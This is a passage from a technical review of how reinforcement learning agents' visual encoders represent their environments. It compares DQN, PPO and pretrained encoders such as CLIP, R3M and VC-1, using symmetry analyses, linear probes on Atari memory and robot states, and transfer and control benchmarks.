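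The study's third algorithm, SARSA(n), is value-based like DQN but learns from fresh attempts, as PPO does. In a smaller labyrinth with four choices, it grouped symmetric positions as DQN did and showed only weak grouping by action. This suggests that the difference between DQN and PPO comes from the learning objective rather than the data collection. However, Halvagal and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the goal to help SARSA(n) learn. Symmetric positions are equally far from the goal, so this extra reward could have encouraged the grouping.

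The evidence outside the maze is weaker. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the input is four numbers rather than an image. Both algorithms gave similar features to states with the same action, but only DQN gave mirror-image states more similar features than random pairs. In the video game Pong, DQN gave mirrored screens only slightly more similar features than random pairs. PPO's grouping of states by action appeared late in the network and was strongest in the layers that produce the policy, so the encoders differed less than the full agents did. Neither game has a known exact reduction, and mirror images are only some of the pairs that might be equivalent. Halvagal and colleagues also suggest that convolutional layers, which process small regions of the image, are poorly suited to represent a symmetry of the whole screen.

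### Transfer between Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN to transfer better than PPO between games with reflection symmetry. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers, and then trained the agents on one of the other two games for 20 million steps. The table compares these agents with agents that started the second game from random weights. It gives the mean and standard deviation of the score over the last 200 episodes, with three seeds per condition.

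| First game → second game | DQN, random start | DQN, after first game | PPO, random start | PPO, after first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 4.90 ± 1.4 | 5.13 ± 0.4 | 4.73 ± 1.0 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 5.45 ± 0.1 | 5.13 ± 0.4 | 5.06 ± 0.2 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 ± 1.4 | 12.69 ± 0.4 | 2.12 ± 2.9 | −1.67 ± 0.6 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 ± 1.4 | 5.89 ± 1.9 | 2.12 ± 2.9 | −2.05 ± 3.6 |
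| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 ± 2.1 | 19.29 ± 3.0 | 15.72 ± 0.3 | 15.17 ± 4.0 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 ± 2.1 | 20.17 ± 2.3 | 15.72 ± 0.3 | 16.82 ± 1.5 |

DQN scored higher after pretraining in five of the six cases and PPO in only one. But most of DQN's gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and one is 0.02 points. The largest change in the table is DQN's loss of nearly six points when moving from Space Invaders to Pong.

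Halvagal and colleagues attribute this failure to a change in the direction of symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. But they also classify Breakout as vertical, and DQN improved slightly when moving from Breakout to Pong, so the direction of symmetry can't be the whole explanation.

They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and propose testing for causation by training PPO with an extra loss that makes it represent the MDP's symmetry. The encoder also kept learning during the second game, so the scores reflect how good a starting point the first game provided, not how useful its features would have been if frozen. When the agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, transfer was neutral or negative, though those runs had only one seed.

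### Learning values can also weaken generalisation

Other work gives reasons to doubt that value-based features are generally better for transfer. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal difference learning, the method by which DQN trains its value estimates. They split the error in the estimates into components, each with a number $\lambda_i$ that measures how smoothly it varies from one state to the next. A component with $\lambda_i=1$ is constant, and one with $\lambda_i=-1$ switches sign, on average, at every step. When the agent stores its values in a simple table, the error in each component shrinks as

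$$e_i(t)=e_i(0)\,\exp\!\left(-t\,(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the rate is 0.01 for the constant component and 1.99 for the one that switches sign, about 200 times faster. The agent therefore learns abrupt differences between neighbouring states first and the broad pattern of values much later. Lyle and colleagues argue that learning these differences early leads a neural network to form features that keep states separate.

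To test this, they took one training step on a single state, recorded how much the value of every other state changed, and repeated this for many states. The rank of the resulting matrix shows how independently the network treats the states. The matrix has full rank for a lookup table, because each update changes only one entry, and rank 1 for a network with a single parameter.

DQN's rank rose above that of an untrained network in Atari games with frequent rewards, but stayed low when there was no reward. In Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, value networks trained separately from the policy had a higher rank than networks trained with policy gradients, at least early in training. This agrees with *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), which found that Q-learning networks tend to memorise their training data much like a lookup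 table.

These results may be compatible with the labyrinth study. The labyrinth gives a reward only at the goal, while Lyle and colleagues found the effect in games with frequent rewards. A network could also group the 2.4% of pairs that are symmetric and still keep most other states apart.

Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks to copy the final policies of PPO agents. In several Procgen games, the copies scored higher than the originals on new levels. Lyle and colleagues think the copies did better because they learned from fixed targets, without any value loss. If so, some of the brittleness of reward-trained networks comes from how they learn a policy rather than from the policy itself.

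### One agent can have two encoders

Many agents use one encoder for both the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates value, but each can have its own. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs.

They use an imaginary factory agent that accepts or rejects parts to explain why the actor and the critic might need different features. The actor needs only two feature vectors, one for good parts and one for defective ones. The critic has to predict the total future reward, which depends on how many parts remain. The number of remaining parts doesn't help judge the current one, so the best features for the critic would not let the actor choose the right action.

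Garcin and colleagues found a similar division in experiments on Procgen. They estimated how much the features reduce uncertainty about several quantities, a measure called mutual information. The table shows how these estimates change for PPO when the actor and critic have separate encoders instead of a shared one.

| What the features help to identify | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
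| The training level | −20% | +35% |
| The return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive images | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are successive | −96% | +324% |

Although both encoders belong to the same agent and learn from the same reward, a test would show that only one encoder's features identify the level well. Features that identify the training level can hurt generalisation by making it easier for the agent to memorise solutions that won't work on other levels.

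The actor's 37% gain in information about the return is surprising, because the value loss no longer trains the actor's encoder once the encoders are separated. Garcin and colleagues traced the gain to the data. The critic's estimates influence which actions the policy learns to take, and so which images the agent sees. After the separation, those images contained more information about the return, but the actor's encoder extracted about the same fraction of it as before. A change in the algorithm can therefore alter the features indirectly, by changing the agent's experience.

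### When a different task leaves the features unchanged

The studies so far varied the algorithm or the loss. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, kept the algorithm fixed and changed the task. They trained PPO agents to find named objects, such as a fridge, in detailed scans of real rooms. They randomly split the objects into two sets, A and B, and trained some agents to find only objects in A and others only objects in B.

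Each agent's encoder was either SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, or a 35-layer ResNet of similar size. Wijmans and colleagues kept the rest of the network small, with about 20% of the parameters, because a larger one could have learned the task even with a frozen, untrained encoder.

They compared encoders with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). This finds the combinations of features in one network that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation for the $k$th pair of combinations, and $\alpha_k$ is a weight that reflects how much of the network's activity the combination accounts for, the distance is

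$$D=1-\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k\rho_k}{\sum_k\alpha_k}$$

The distance has no natural unit, so Wijmans and colleagues compared it with the distance between agents trained on the same objects from different random seeds. An encoder trained on A and one trained on B were no further apart than two encoders trained on the same set. This held for both architectures and in four other environments.

The features were also reusable. A new policy using a frozen encoder trained on A learned to find the objects in B with less training than an agent that started from scratch. Adapting the old policy was even faster. In another experiment, the agents had to reach given coordinates in differently furnished versions of one apartment. Changing the layouts had no measurable effect on the encoder here either, and the features transferred.

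These results count against the idea that reward always produces features specialised to one goal. But Wijmans and colleagues caution that their tasks were quite similar. In the object task, both groups of agents moved through the same rooms, and the target's name entered the network only after the encoder. An encoder that has to support the search for many objects would probably benefit from representing the whole room. The test also could not detect an effect of the task smaller than the distance between seeds.

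### Which properties go with good transfer

Wijmans and colleagues gave each agent many targets. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) instead trained DQN agents to reach a single position in a small maze. They then froze the encoders and trained new value networks for each of 173 goal positions. The 150 encoders differed in activation function, auxiliary loss and random seed, and testing each one on every goal gave 25,950 combinations of encoder and task.

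Encoders with the standard ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, transferred well to goals near the original. For distant goals, many did much worse than learning from scratch. Some auxiliary losses helped, but reconstructing the image and predicting the reward generally did not.

The activation function mattered more than any auxiliary loss. Fuzzy tiling activation (FTA) turns each of the encoder's 32 outputs into 20 numbers, most of them zero. Almost all the FTA encoders beat learning from scratch, including those trained on reward alone, and they did about as well on distant goals as on near ones. The larger number of features doesn't explain this, because ReLU encoders with 640 features still transferred poorly to distant goals. Training on reward therefore didn't inevitably lead to poor transfer in this maze.

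Wang and colleagues then asked which properties the best encoders had in common. The closest to the everyday sense of "narrow" is the opposite of what they call diversity:

$$\text{Diversity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\min\!\left(\frac{v_{ij}}{x_{ij}},\,1\right)$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the difference in estimated value between states $i$ and $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is the distance between their features, each divided by its largest value over all pairs. (The original adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Diversity is high if states with similar values have different features, and low if the encoder gives them similar features, which makes the encoder specialised to one value function.

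The table lists the properties of the encoders that transferred best in the maze and those of Rainbow, a more advanced version of DQN, on Atari.

| Property | High when | Best maze encoders | Rainbow on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change gradually as the features change | High | High |
| Dynamics awareness | Successive states have closer features than random pairs | Medium to high | Medium to low |
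| Diversity | States with similar values have different features | Medium to high | Medium |
| Orthogonality | Different states have unrelated feature vectors | Medium | High |
| Sparsity | Most features are zero for any one state | Medium | High |

Among the ReLU encoders, low complexity reduction and low diversity were associated with poor transfer, but sparsity was not clearly related to it. The sparsity of the virtual rodent's features is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how well they would transfer.

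The Atari test used different modes of the same game, such as Freeway with heavier and faster traffic. Rainbow's frozen features generally allowed faster learning in a new mode than starting from scratch, while frozen random features generally failed. Rainbow's lower dynamics awareness suggests that this property depends on the environment. These relationships are all correlations across encoders, and Wang and colleagues did not change one property while holding the others fixed.

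The diversity result complicates the argument that DQN's grouping of symmetric states helps transfer. An MDP's symmetry depends on where the reward is. In the two-by-two grid, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are equivalent because reflection across the diagonal swaps them and leaves the goal at $s_4$ in place. If the goal moves to $s_2$, $s_3$ becomes the square furthest from it, and an encoder that had merged the two could not distinguish them. Grouping by symmetry could therefore help when the new task has the same symmetry and hurt when a new goal breaks it.

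### What a comparison with a pretrained encoder must specify

A comparison with a pretrained encoder should name the reinforcement learning algorithm, any auxiliary losses, and the layer that supplies the features. It should also state whether the actor and critic share an encoder and, if not, which one's features it uses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a good example of this kind of control, compares four algorithms on Atari with identical networks, always at the last layer before the outputs, and treats the hyperparameters as part of each algorithm.

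The description of the task should include how often the agent receives reward, how many goals it has, and how much of the environment it sees. For a transfer test, readers also need to know how much the new task differs from the old one and whether the encoder stays frozen. The description should also include the activation function, which has nothing to do with reward but could be the reason a pretrained encoder does better.

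The comparison needs several seeds, because the distance between a pretrained encoder and a PPO encoder means little without knowing how much PPO encoders trained with different seeds differ from each other. It also needs the distance between PPO and DQN encoders. If that distance is just as large as the distance between the pretrained and PPO encoders, the result describes a particular algorithm rather than reward training as a whole.

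## What information can be read out of each kind of encoder?

Lindsay and colleagues probed the rodent's encoder for only three quantities, all of which matter for earning reward. A broader test needs labels for many aspects of the scene, including ones the agent could safely ignore. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, got such labels easily from the memory of the Atari 2600 games console.

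### How the Atari benchmark works

The console has 128 bytes of working memory, where each game stores variables such as the ball's position, the score and the number of lives left. Anand and colleagues used annotated copies of the games' code to work out which byte holds which variable. They identified 308 variables across 22 games, and their software reads the values at every frame.

Anand and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the frozen encoder for each variable, using 35,000 frames for training and 10,000 new ones for testing. Each variable is a byte, so the probe chooses among 256 possible values. They left out variables that hardly vary, since a probe could score well on those by always giving the same answer. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe.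 A near miss gets no credit, so placing the ball one pixel off counts the same as placing it on the wrong side of the screen.

The encoders share one small convolutional architecture with 256 output features. Four of them learned without reward or labels: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that predicts the pixels of the next frame, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), and Anand and colleagues' method, ST-DIM. ST-DIM is also contrastive, but it learns to match a whole frame with each patch of the next frame, and each patch with the patch in the same place one frame later. The comparison also includes an untrained encoder, a supervised encoder trained on the labels, and a baseline that always guesses the most common value.

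The table shows the F1 scores on frames collected by a trained PPO agent.

| Variables | Supervised | ST-DIM | CPC | Pixel prediction | VAE | Untrained | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Position of other objects | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
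| On-screen displays (score, clock, lives) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Mean over the games | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The VAE does no better on average than an encoder with random weights, so training without reward does not guarantee informative features. Information about small objects, such as balls and missiles, is the hardest to read out of every encoder. Of the trained encoders, the two with pixel-based losses do worst on small objects, which Anand and colleagues attribute to how few pixels these objects cover.

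Contrastive losses have a different weakness, which is clearest in Boxing. The screen includes a clock, which is enough to tell which frame follows which. CPC's features gave an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but at most 0.19 for the coordinates of the two boxers. Pixel prediction scored 0.27 for the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 for the boxers. (These figures come from frames of random play, on which most scores are a little higher.) ST-DIM did well on both, presumably because most patches don't contain the clock.

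### Probing a trained PPO agent

The scores above used PPO only to collect frames. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed the features that PPO agents had learned from reward over 50 million frames of play. These features had a mean F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the untrained encoder and 0.62 for ST-DIM on frames from the same source. The agents used the same encoder architecture and number of features, so neither can explain the difference.

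The PPO encoder scored lower than the untrained encoder in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids, and scored higher only in Tennis. The lower scores suggest that training on reward made those games' variables harder to read out.

Failed training does not fully explain why the PPO agent's encoder does worse than the untrained one. Without the five games in which the agent's average score was zero or negative, the probe result is still lower for the PPO encoder (0.26) than for the untrained encoder (0.35). The excluded games include Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never scored and the probe result was 0.07 for its encoder and 0.68 for the untrained one.

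A better explanation may be that the probe reads features close to the network's output. A single linear layer turns these 256 features into the policy, and another turns them into the value estimate. In Halvagal and colleagues' experiments, PPO's grouping by action was strongest near the policy output. A probe would predict exact coordinates poorly from features grouped this way, though the encoder's earlier layers could still contain those coordinates.

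This is the most direct evidence so far that reward-trained features are narrow, meaning that they retain less about the scene. The good probe results for the rodent are consistent with this because they concerned quantities that its reward depended on. Anand and colleagues call their result preliminary and say it needs checking with other policies and models.

### Decoding from fixed reinforcement learning weights

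An earlier experiment asked a similar question with different targets. Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, trained agents on six Atari games with A3C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value estimate. They fixed the weights and attached new decoders to the layer that feeds the policy and value outputs. The decoders had to solve four tasks that researchers use for self-supervision:

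- rebuild the image with a VAE;
- classify the immediate reward as positive, zero or negative;
- find the one frame in a short sequence that comes from another moment in the game (frame check);
- infer the actions taken between frames.

The table gives each decoder's performance as a percentage of what a network achieved when all its layers trained on that task.

| Target | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
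|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | 71% | – | 72% | 65% | – |
| Reward | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
| Frame check | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Actions | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |

The image decoder's training diverged in several games, which probably explains the blanks. In Pong, the reward and the frame check were almost fully recoverable, and in Breakout the fixed features did better than full training on the frame check. In the other games, the losses were large. The decoders did even worse on frames from random play, which suggests the features were suited to the screens the trained policy visits.

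The low figures for reward are surprising, since these agents learned only from reward. This is possibly because the agent estimates long-run return, which doesn't require separating a reward due now from one due a few steps later. The features did contain what the agents needed to play. When Shelhamer and colleagues erased only the policy and value outputs and retrained the network, it regained its performance far faster than it had first learned to play.

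Shelhamer and colleagues tentatively conclude that the features are narrowly tuned to the task. But any encoder is likely to lose to a network trained specifically for the target, and a self-supervised encoder might have lost by as much. They also report no results for an untrained encoder. Anand and colleagues' result, though reported only in a short appendix, is therefore stronger evidence.

### General-purpose encoders on Atari screens

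The self-supervised encoders in the Atari benchmark learned from frames of the games. Khan, Srivatsa and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need*, applied the benchmark to a frozen CLIP encoder, which had not been trained on those frames. With one set of 512 features for the whole screen, CLIP beat the VAE on average but not the best of Anand and colleagues' methods. Khan and colleagues then cut the screen into grids of four and sixteen patches, encoded each patch separately, and joined the patch features to the whole-screen features. This version beat the best earlier result in all but two games, by 5% on average.

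The improvement suggests that CLIP's features for a whole screen miss local detail that features for each patch capture. But 21 sets of features make 10,752 numbers, compared with 256 in the original benchmark, and a linear probe can do more with a longer input. One comparison partly separates these explanations by using five sets of features in each case. The whole screen plus a grid of four patches did better than the whole screen plus four patches chosen for their movement, so the number of features isn't all that matters, and covering the whole screen with patches seems to help.

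Khan and colleagues report scores for each game but not for each type of variable, so their results can't show whether CLIP misses balls and missiles in particular. They also tried to adapt CLIP's features to Atari by training extra layers on the games' frames with self-supervised losses. The best method improved scores by 3% on average, and several made the features worse.

### Do good probe scores predict good control?

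An encoder could represent every byte of the Atari console's memory and still be a poor basis for learning to play. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether probes can replace training agents, which is slow and noisy, as a way to evaluate encoders. They pretrained encoders without reward on recorded play from nine Atari games, mainly by having each encoder predict its own future features. The encoders differed in size, loss function, and the network that made the predictions.

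Zhang and colleagues fitted two linear probes to the frozen features, one to predict whether the current frame brings a reward and the other to predict which action a fully trained DQN would take. To measure control, they trained Rainbow agents on the same frozen features for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per game. Each run took 8 to 12 hours, compared with ten minutes for the reward probe.

The reward probe ranked the nine encoders in the paper's main table in nearly the same order as their control performance, with a rank correlation that works out at about 0.93. The encoder with the lowest reward F1, 52.7 out of 100, reached 24% of the human score, and the one with the highest, 70.3, reached 96%. The paper's abstract says that both probes correlate strongly with control, but the reported correlations for the action probe are only 0.39 and 0.57, depending on how one averages the scores.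 The reward probe was less reliable for single games, and its correlation with control was clearly significant in only three of the nine.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Atari memory benchmark on their encoders for the four games that the two studies share. Its scores correlated with control performance at 0.53, just short of significance, compared with 0.78 for the reward probe. With so few encoders the difference could be chance, but it makes sense that information about what leads to reward is more useful for control than information about everything on the screen.

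Two related studies used similar probes. Goulão and Oliveira (2022), in *Pretraining the Vision Transformer Using Self-Supervised Methods*, trained a small vision transformer on Atari frames with five self-supervised methods. The method that did best on an expert-action probe and on most measures of control includes checking whether three frames are in the right order. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, used both of Zhang and colleagues' probes and found that performance on the control task also depends on how many independent directions the features have.

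All of this evidence comes from encoders pretrained without the game's reward, and it may not carry over to reward-trained encoders like those in the A3C agents. In Beam Rider, a decoder recovered reward from these agents' features at only a quarter of the full-training level, yet the agents outscored the original DQN in all six games.

### Predicting the full state of a robot scene

In robotics, the simulator can supply the labels for the probes. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained encoders, including CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, MAE (trained by masked reconstruction), a ResNet trained to classify photographs, and R3M (trained on first-person video of people). The probes predict each object's position, orientation, size and material, as well as the lighting, the robot's joint angles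 and the pose of its gripper.

To probe a single object in a scene with several, Dong and colleagues average the encoder's features inside a box around that object and apply a linear layer to the average. For each variable, they rescale the results so that the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1. An encoder's overall score is the mean of its rescaled results across variables, so it is meaningful only relative to the other encoders in the test.

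They then trained a policy by behavioural cloning on each encoder's frozen features, with 50 demonstrations per task, and compared its success rate with the state score. The table also shows the correlation for a simpler probe that measures how well the features separate objects from their background (segmentation).

| Simulated setting | Tasks | Full state and success | Segmentation and success |
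|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld (simple graphics) | 50 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| RoboCasa (household scenes) | 24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 6 | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 4 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Unlike any of the simpler measures, the full-state score had a positive correlation in all four settings. With only nine encoders, however, a correlation of 0.69 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.93. The agreement across settings is more convincing than any single correlation, although all four settings use the same encoders.

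The best single predictor of success varied by setting. It was object size in MetaWorld and RoboCasa, gripper pose for the Google robot, and object orientation for the WidowX robot. Dong and colleagues treat object size as a sign of accurate localisation.

To go beyond correlation, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the encoders in MetaWorld, with and without an extra loss for predicting the state. The extra loss raised all five success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is good evidence that representing the state helps control. But the policies learned by copying demonstrations, and none of the encoders had learned from the policy or value losses of reinforcement learning, so the study does not show how much state information a reward-trained encoder contains or needs.

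### Absent, non-linear or unused

A probe score alone doesn't show whether information is absent, present in a non-linear form, or present but unused. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional decoder to rebuild the screen from two of their frozen encoders, and in Demon Attack the enemies were not in the right places for either one. A decoder with several layers can recover information that a linear probe would miss, so its failure is stronger evidence that the information is absent. This evidence is not conclusive, because the decoder's pixel-by-pixel loss can give little weight to small enemies.

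There is no clear case of an encoder whose features contain information that a linear probe cannot read. The closest is Anand and colleagues' PPO agent in Pong, which averaged 21 points, the maximum. Its features must have contained some information about the ball and its paddle for it to play that well. Yet its average probe score in Pong was 0.09, about the same as the untrained encoder's. The features might represent the positions in a non-linear form, or they might represent only whether to move up or down, and not the exact positions. A probe with a hidden layer could help distinguish these possibilities, but Anand and colleagues fitted only linear probes.

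The MAE encoder may contain information that its policy doesn't use. In the WidowX setting, it was the best of the nine encoders at predicting the position and shape of objects, but its policy did worse than expected from its overall state score. Dong and colleagues argue that this happened because position and shape had little to do with success in these tasks, while MAE did poorly on the variables that mattered more. They did not test whether removing the position information from the features made the policy worse, so the policy may have used some of it.

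## Do pretrained encoders give better control than encoders trained from scratch?

Dong and colleagues trained their robot policies by behavioural cloning, and so did most of the researchers who have compared pretrained encoders with training from scratch. In cloning, the policy $\pi$ turns the features $x_t$ into an action, and the loss is the squared distance between that action and the demonstrator's action $a_t$:

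$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert a_t-\pi(x_t)\rVert^2$$

An encoder trained from scratch to imitate demonstrations learns from the demonstrator's actions, not from reward. If a pretrained encoder beats it, the result shows that pretraining helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it is not evidence about features learned from reward. Far fewer experiments compare pretrained encoders with encoders trained by reinforcement learning, and their results are mixed.

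### Frozen encoders and cloned policies

In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained policies by behavior cloning in four simulated settings. In Habitat, an agent moves through scans of real rooms to a place shown in a picture. The other three use the MuJoCo physics simulator. The DeepMind Control Suite has simple bodies that walk, run or reach, Adroit has a robotic hand, and Franka Kitchen has an arm that opens doors and turns knobs. The policies learned from 10,000 demonstrations per scene in Habitat and from 25 to 100 per task in the others.

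Parisi and colleagues tested frozen encoders that had not been trained on any images from the Habitat or MuJoCo simulators. The encoders included ResNets trained on labelled photographs, CLIP, and MoCo, a contrastive method. The study compared these with a five-layer convolutional network trained along with the policy, the same network frozen at its random weights, and the true state of the scene, taken from the simulator. Every pretrained encoder did better than training from scratch. MoCo also matched the true state in Habitat, but no encoder matched it in the MuJoCo settings.

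Parisi and colleagues closed that gap by changing the encoder. MoCo did best on average when trained on cropped but not recoloured copies of each image. Features from earlier layers suited the fine movements in MuJoCo, while features from the last layer suited navigation. Joining the features of three layers gave a single encoder that rivalled the true state in all four settings and beat it in Franka Kitchen. An encoder can outperform the true state because the true state, though complete, isn't necessarily in the form that is easiest to learn from.

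Parisi and colleagues chose behavior cloning because reinforcement learning with so many encoders would have taken too much compute. The network they trained from scratch was at a disadvantage because it had at most 100 demonstrations per MuJoCo task and no data augmentation.

### A stronger baseline

In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) kept a small convolutional network and added that augmentation, shifting each training image a few pixels in a random direction. They compared it with three frozen encoders: R3M; MVP, a vision transformer trained by masked reconstruction on pictures of people handling objects; and the encoder that Parisi and colleagues had built from MoCo. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained by behaviour cloning.

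| Task | From scratch | From scratch, with random shifts | Best of the three frozen encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen (simulated hand) | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Move an object (simulated hand) | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| Reach (real robot) | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Pick up (real robot) | 25 | 55 | 35 |

Hansen and colleagues also cloned policies for five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The network with random shifts beat the best frozen encoder on five of the nine tasks overall. This comparison gives pretraining an advantage, because the last column reports whichever of the three encoders did best on each task. The frozen encoders did slightly better with 10 demonstrations per task, and the from-scratch network did better with 100.

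The reinforcement learning experiments are more relevant here. With PPO on eight simulated manipulation tasks, the from-scratch agent did about as well as the agents with frozen encoders on most tasks. Hansen and colleagues gave the from-scratch agent a convolutional network instead of the small vision transformer used as the baseline in the original MVP study. They also tested DrQ-v2, an actor-critic method that learns from stored experience, on the Control Suite. The from-scratch agent was competitive there too, but the agents with frozen encoders trained without random shifts, so the agents differed in both encoder and image augmentation.

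The from-scratch encoders in these two experiments learned from reinforcement learning losses and the designer's assumption that small image shifts don't matter. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these encoders kept up with pretrained ones because the benchmark scenes are visually simple and vary little. They expect pretrained encoders to do better on more realistic tasks.

### CortexBench

In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) assembled a broader test, CortexBench, with 17 tasks in seven suites. Policies learn by behavior cloning in five suites and by reinforcement learning in the other two, ImageNav and Mobile Pick. In ImageNav, an agent in an unfamiliar building must reach the place shown in a picture. In Mobile Pick, a robot on wheels must fetch an object from a cluttered surface.

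Majumdar and colleagues also trained their own encoder, VC-1, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. It learned by masked reconstruction from 5.6 million images, mostly frames of first-person video. They tested it frozen, fine-tuned on the policy's loss, and adapted by further masked reconstruction on images from the task. The table gives success rates, or rescaled returns for the Control Suite.

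| Suite | Policy learning | Transformer from scratch | R3M, frozen | MVP (large), frozen | VC-1, frozen | VC-1, fine-tuned | VC-1, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | Cloning | 44.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 59.3 | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| MetaWorld | Cloning | 49.9 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 22.7 | 96.0 |
| Control Suite | Cloning | 43.5 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 6.7 | 80.9 |
| TriFinger | Cloning | 56.1 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
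| ObjectNav | Cloning | 28.5 | 22.7 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| ImageNav | Reinforcement | 62.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
| Mobile Pick | Reinforcement | 47.6 | 33.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 74.0 | 62.4 |

No frozen encoder is best in every suite. R3M leads in three of the cloning suites but does worse than training from scratch in both reinforcement learning suites, ImageNav and Mobile Pick. In ImageNav it does worse even than a frozen transformer with random weights, which scores 42.1. CLIP scores 52.2 in ImageNav, also below the from-scratch agent, and is only about two points ahead of it in Mobile Pick. MVP and VC-1 beat the from-scratch agent in both suites. Whether pretraining beats learning from reward therefore depends on the pretrained encoder.

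The from-scratch baseline may also be weak. It is a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which is hard to train on a few demonstrations. On Adroit it scored 44.0, while the small network of Hansen and colleagues averaged 63.1 with random shifts. The two studies set up the tasks differently, so the gap is only weak evidence.

Fine-tuning with reward the encoders that had been pretrained without it gave the best results in both reinforcement learning suites, 11 points above the frozen encoder in each. Further masked reconstruction on images from the same environments did not help in these suites, so the frozen encoder probably lacked features specific to the task, not just familiarity with the look of the simulator.

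Majumdar and colleagues also trained encoders from random weights by masked reconstruction on images from each suite, then froze them. This comes closer to separating the effect of the training objective from that of the images. In ImageNav, such an encoder scored 47.6, well below the 62.5 of the transformer trained by reinforcement learning. In Mobile Pick, it scored 51.6, slightly above the reinforcement-trained transformer's 47.6. The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement-trained encoder kept receiving new images during training, while the frozen one had learned from a fixed sample. Still, these results are not evidence that training without reward is better in general.

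### The best encoder depends on how the policy learns

R3M's lead in cloning and its failure in reinforcement learning could come from the tasks, since CortexBench uses different tasks for each. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, instead tried several ways of learning a policy in the same simulated environments. They compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 manipulation tasks, using cloning, reinforcement learning with DrQ-v2, and a visual reward function. With a visual reward function, the agent sees one demonstration and earns more reward the closer its own features come to those of the demonstration. In the simplest version the reward is

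$$r_t=-\lVert x_t-x_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

where $x_{\text{goal}}$ holds the features of the demonstration's last image. Hu and colleagues used a more elaborate distance that matches whole sequences of images.

R3M was the best encoder for cloning but the second worst for visual reward, with a success rate of 25%. The MAE encoder scored almost zero with visual reward in all three environments. Its features made nearly all images in a demonstration look equally similar, so the reward did not track progress on the task.

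The reinforcement learning results also seemed to vary between environments, though noise could explain much of the difference. CLIP was among the best encoders in Meta-World and the worst in Robosuite, another simulator. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the Meta-World experiment with six new seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. They conclude that reinforcement learning is too variable to be a good test of encoders and recommend the other two methods.

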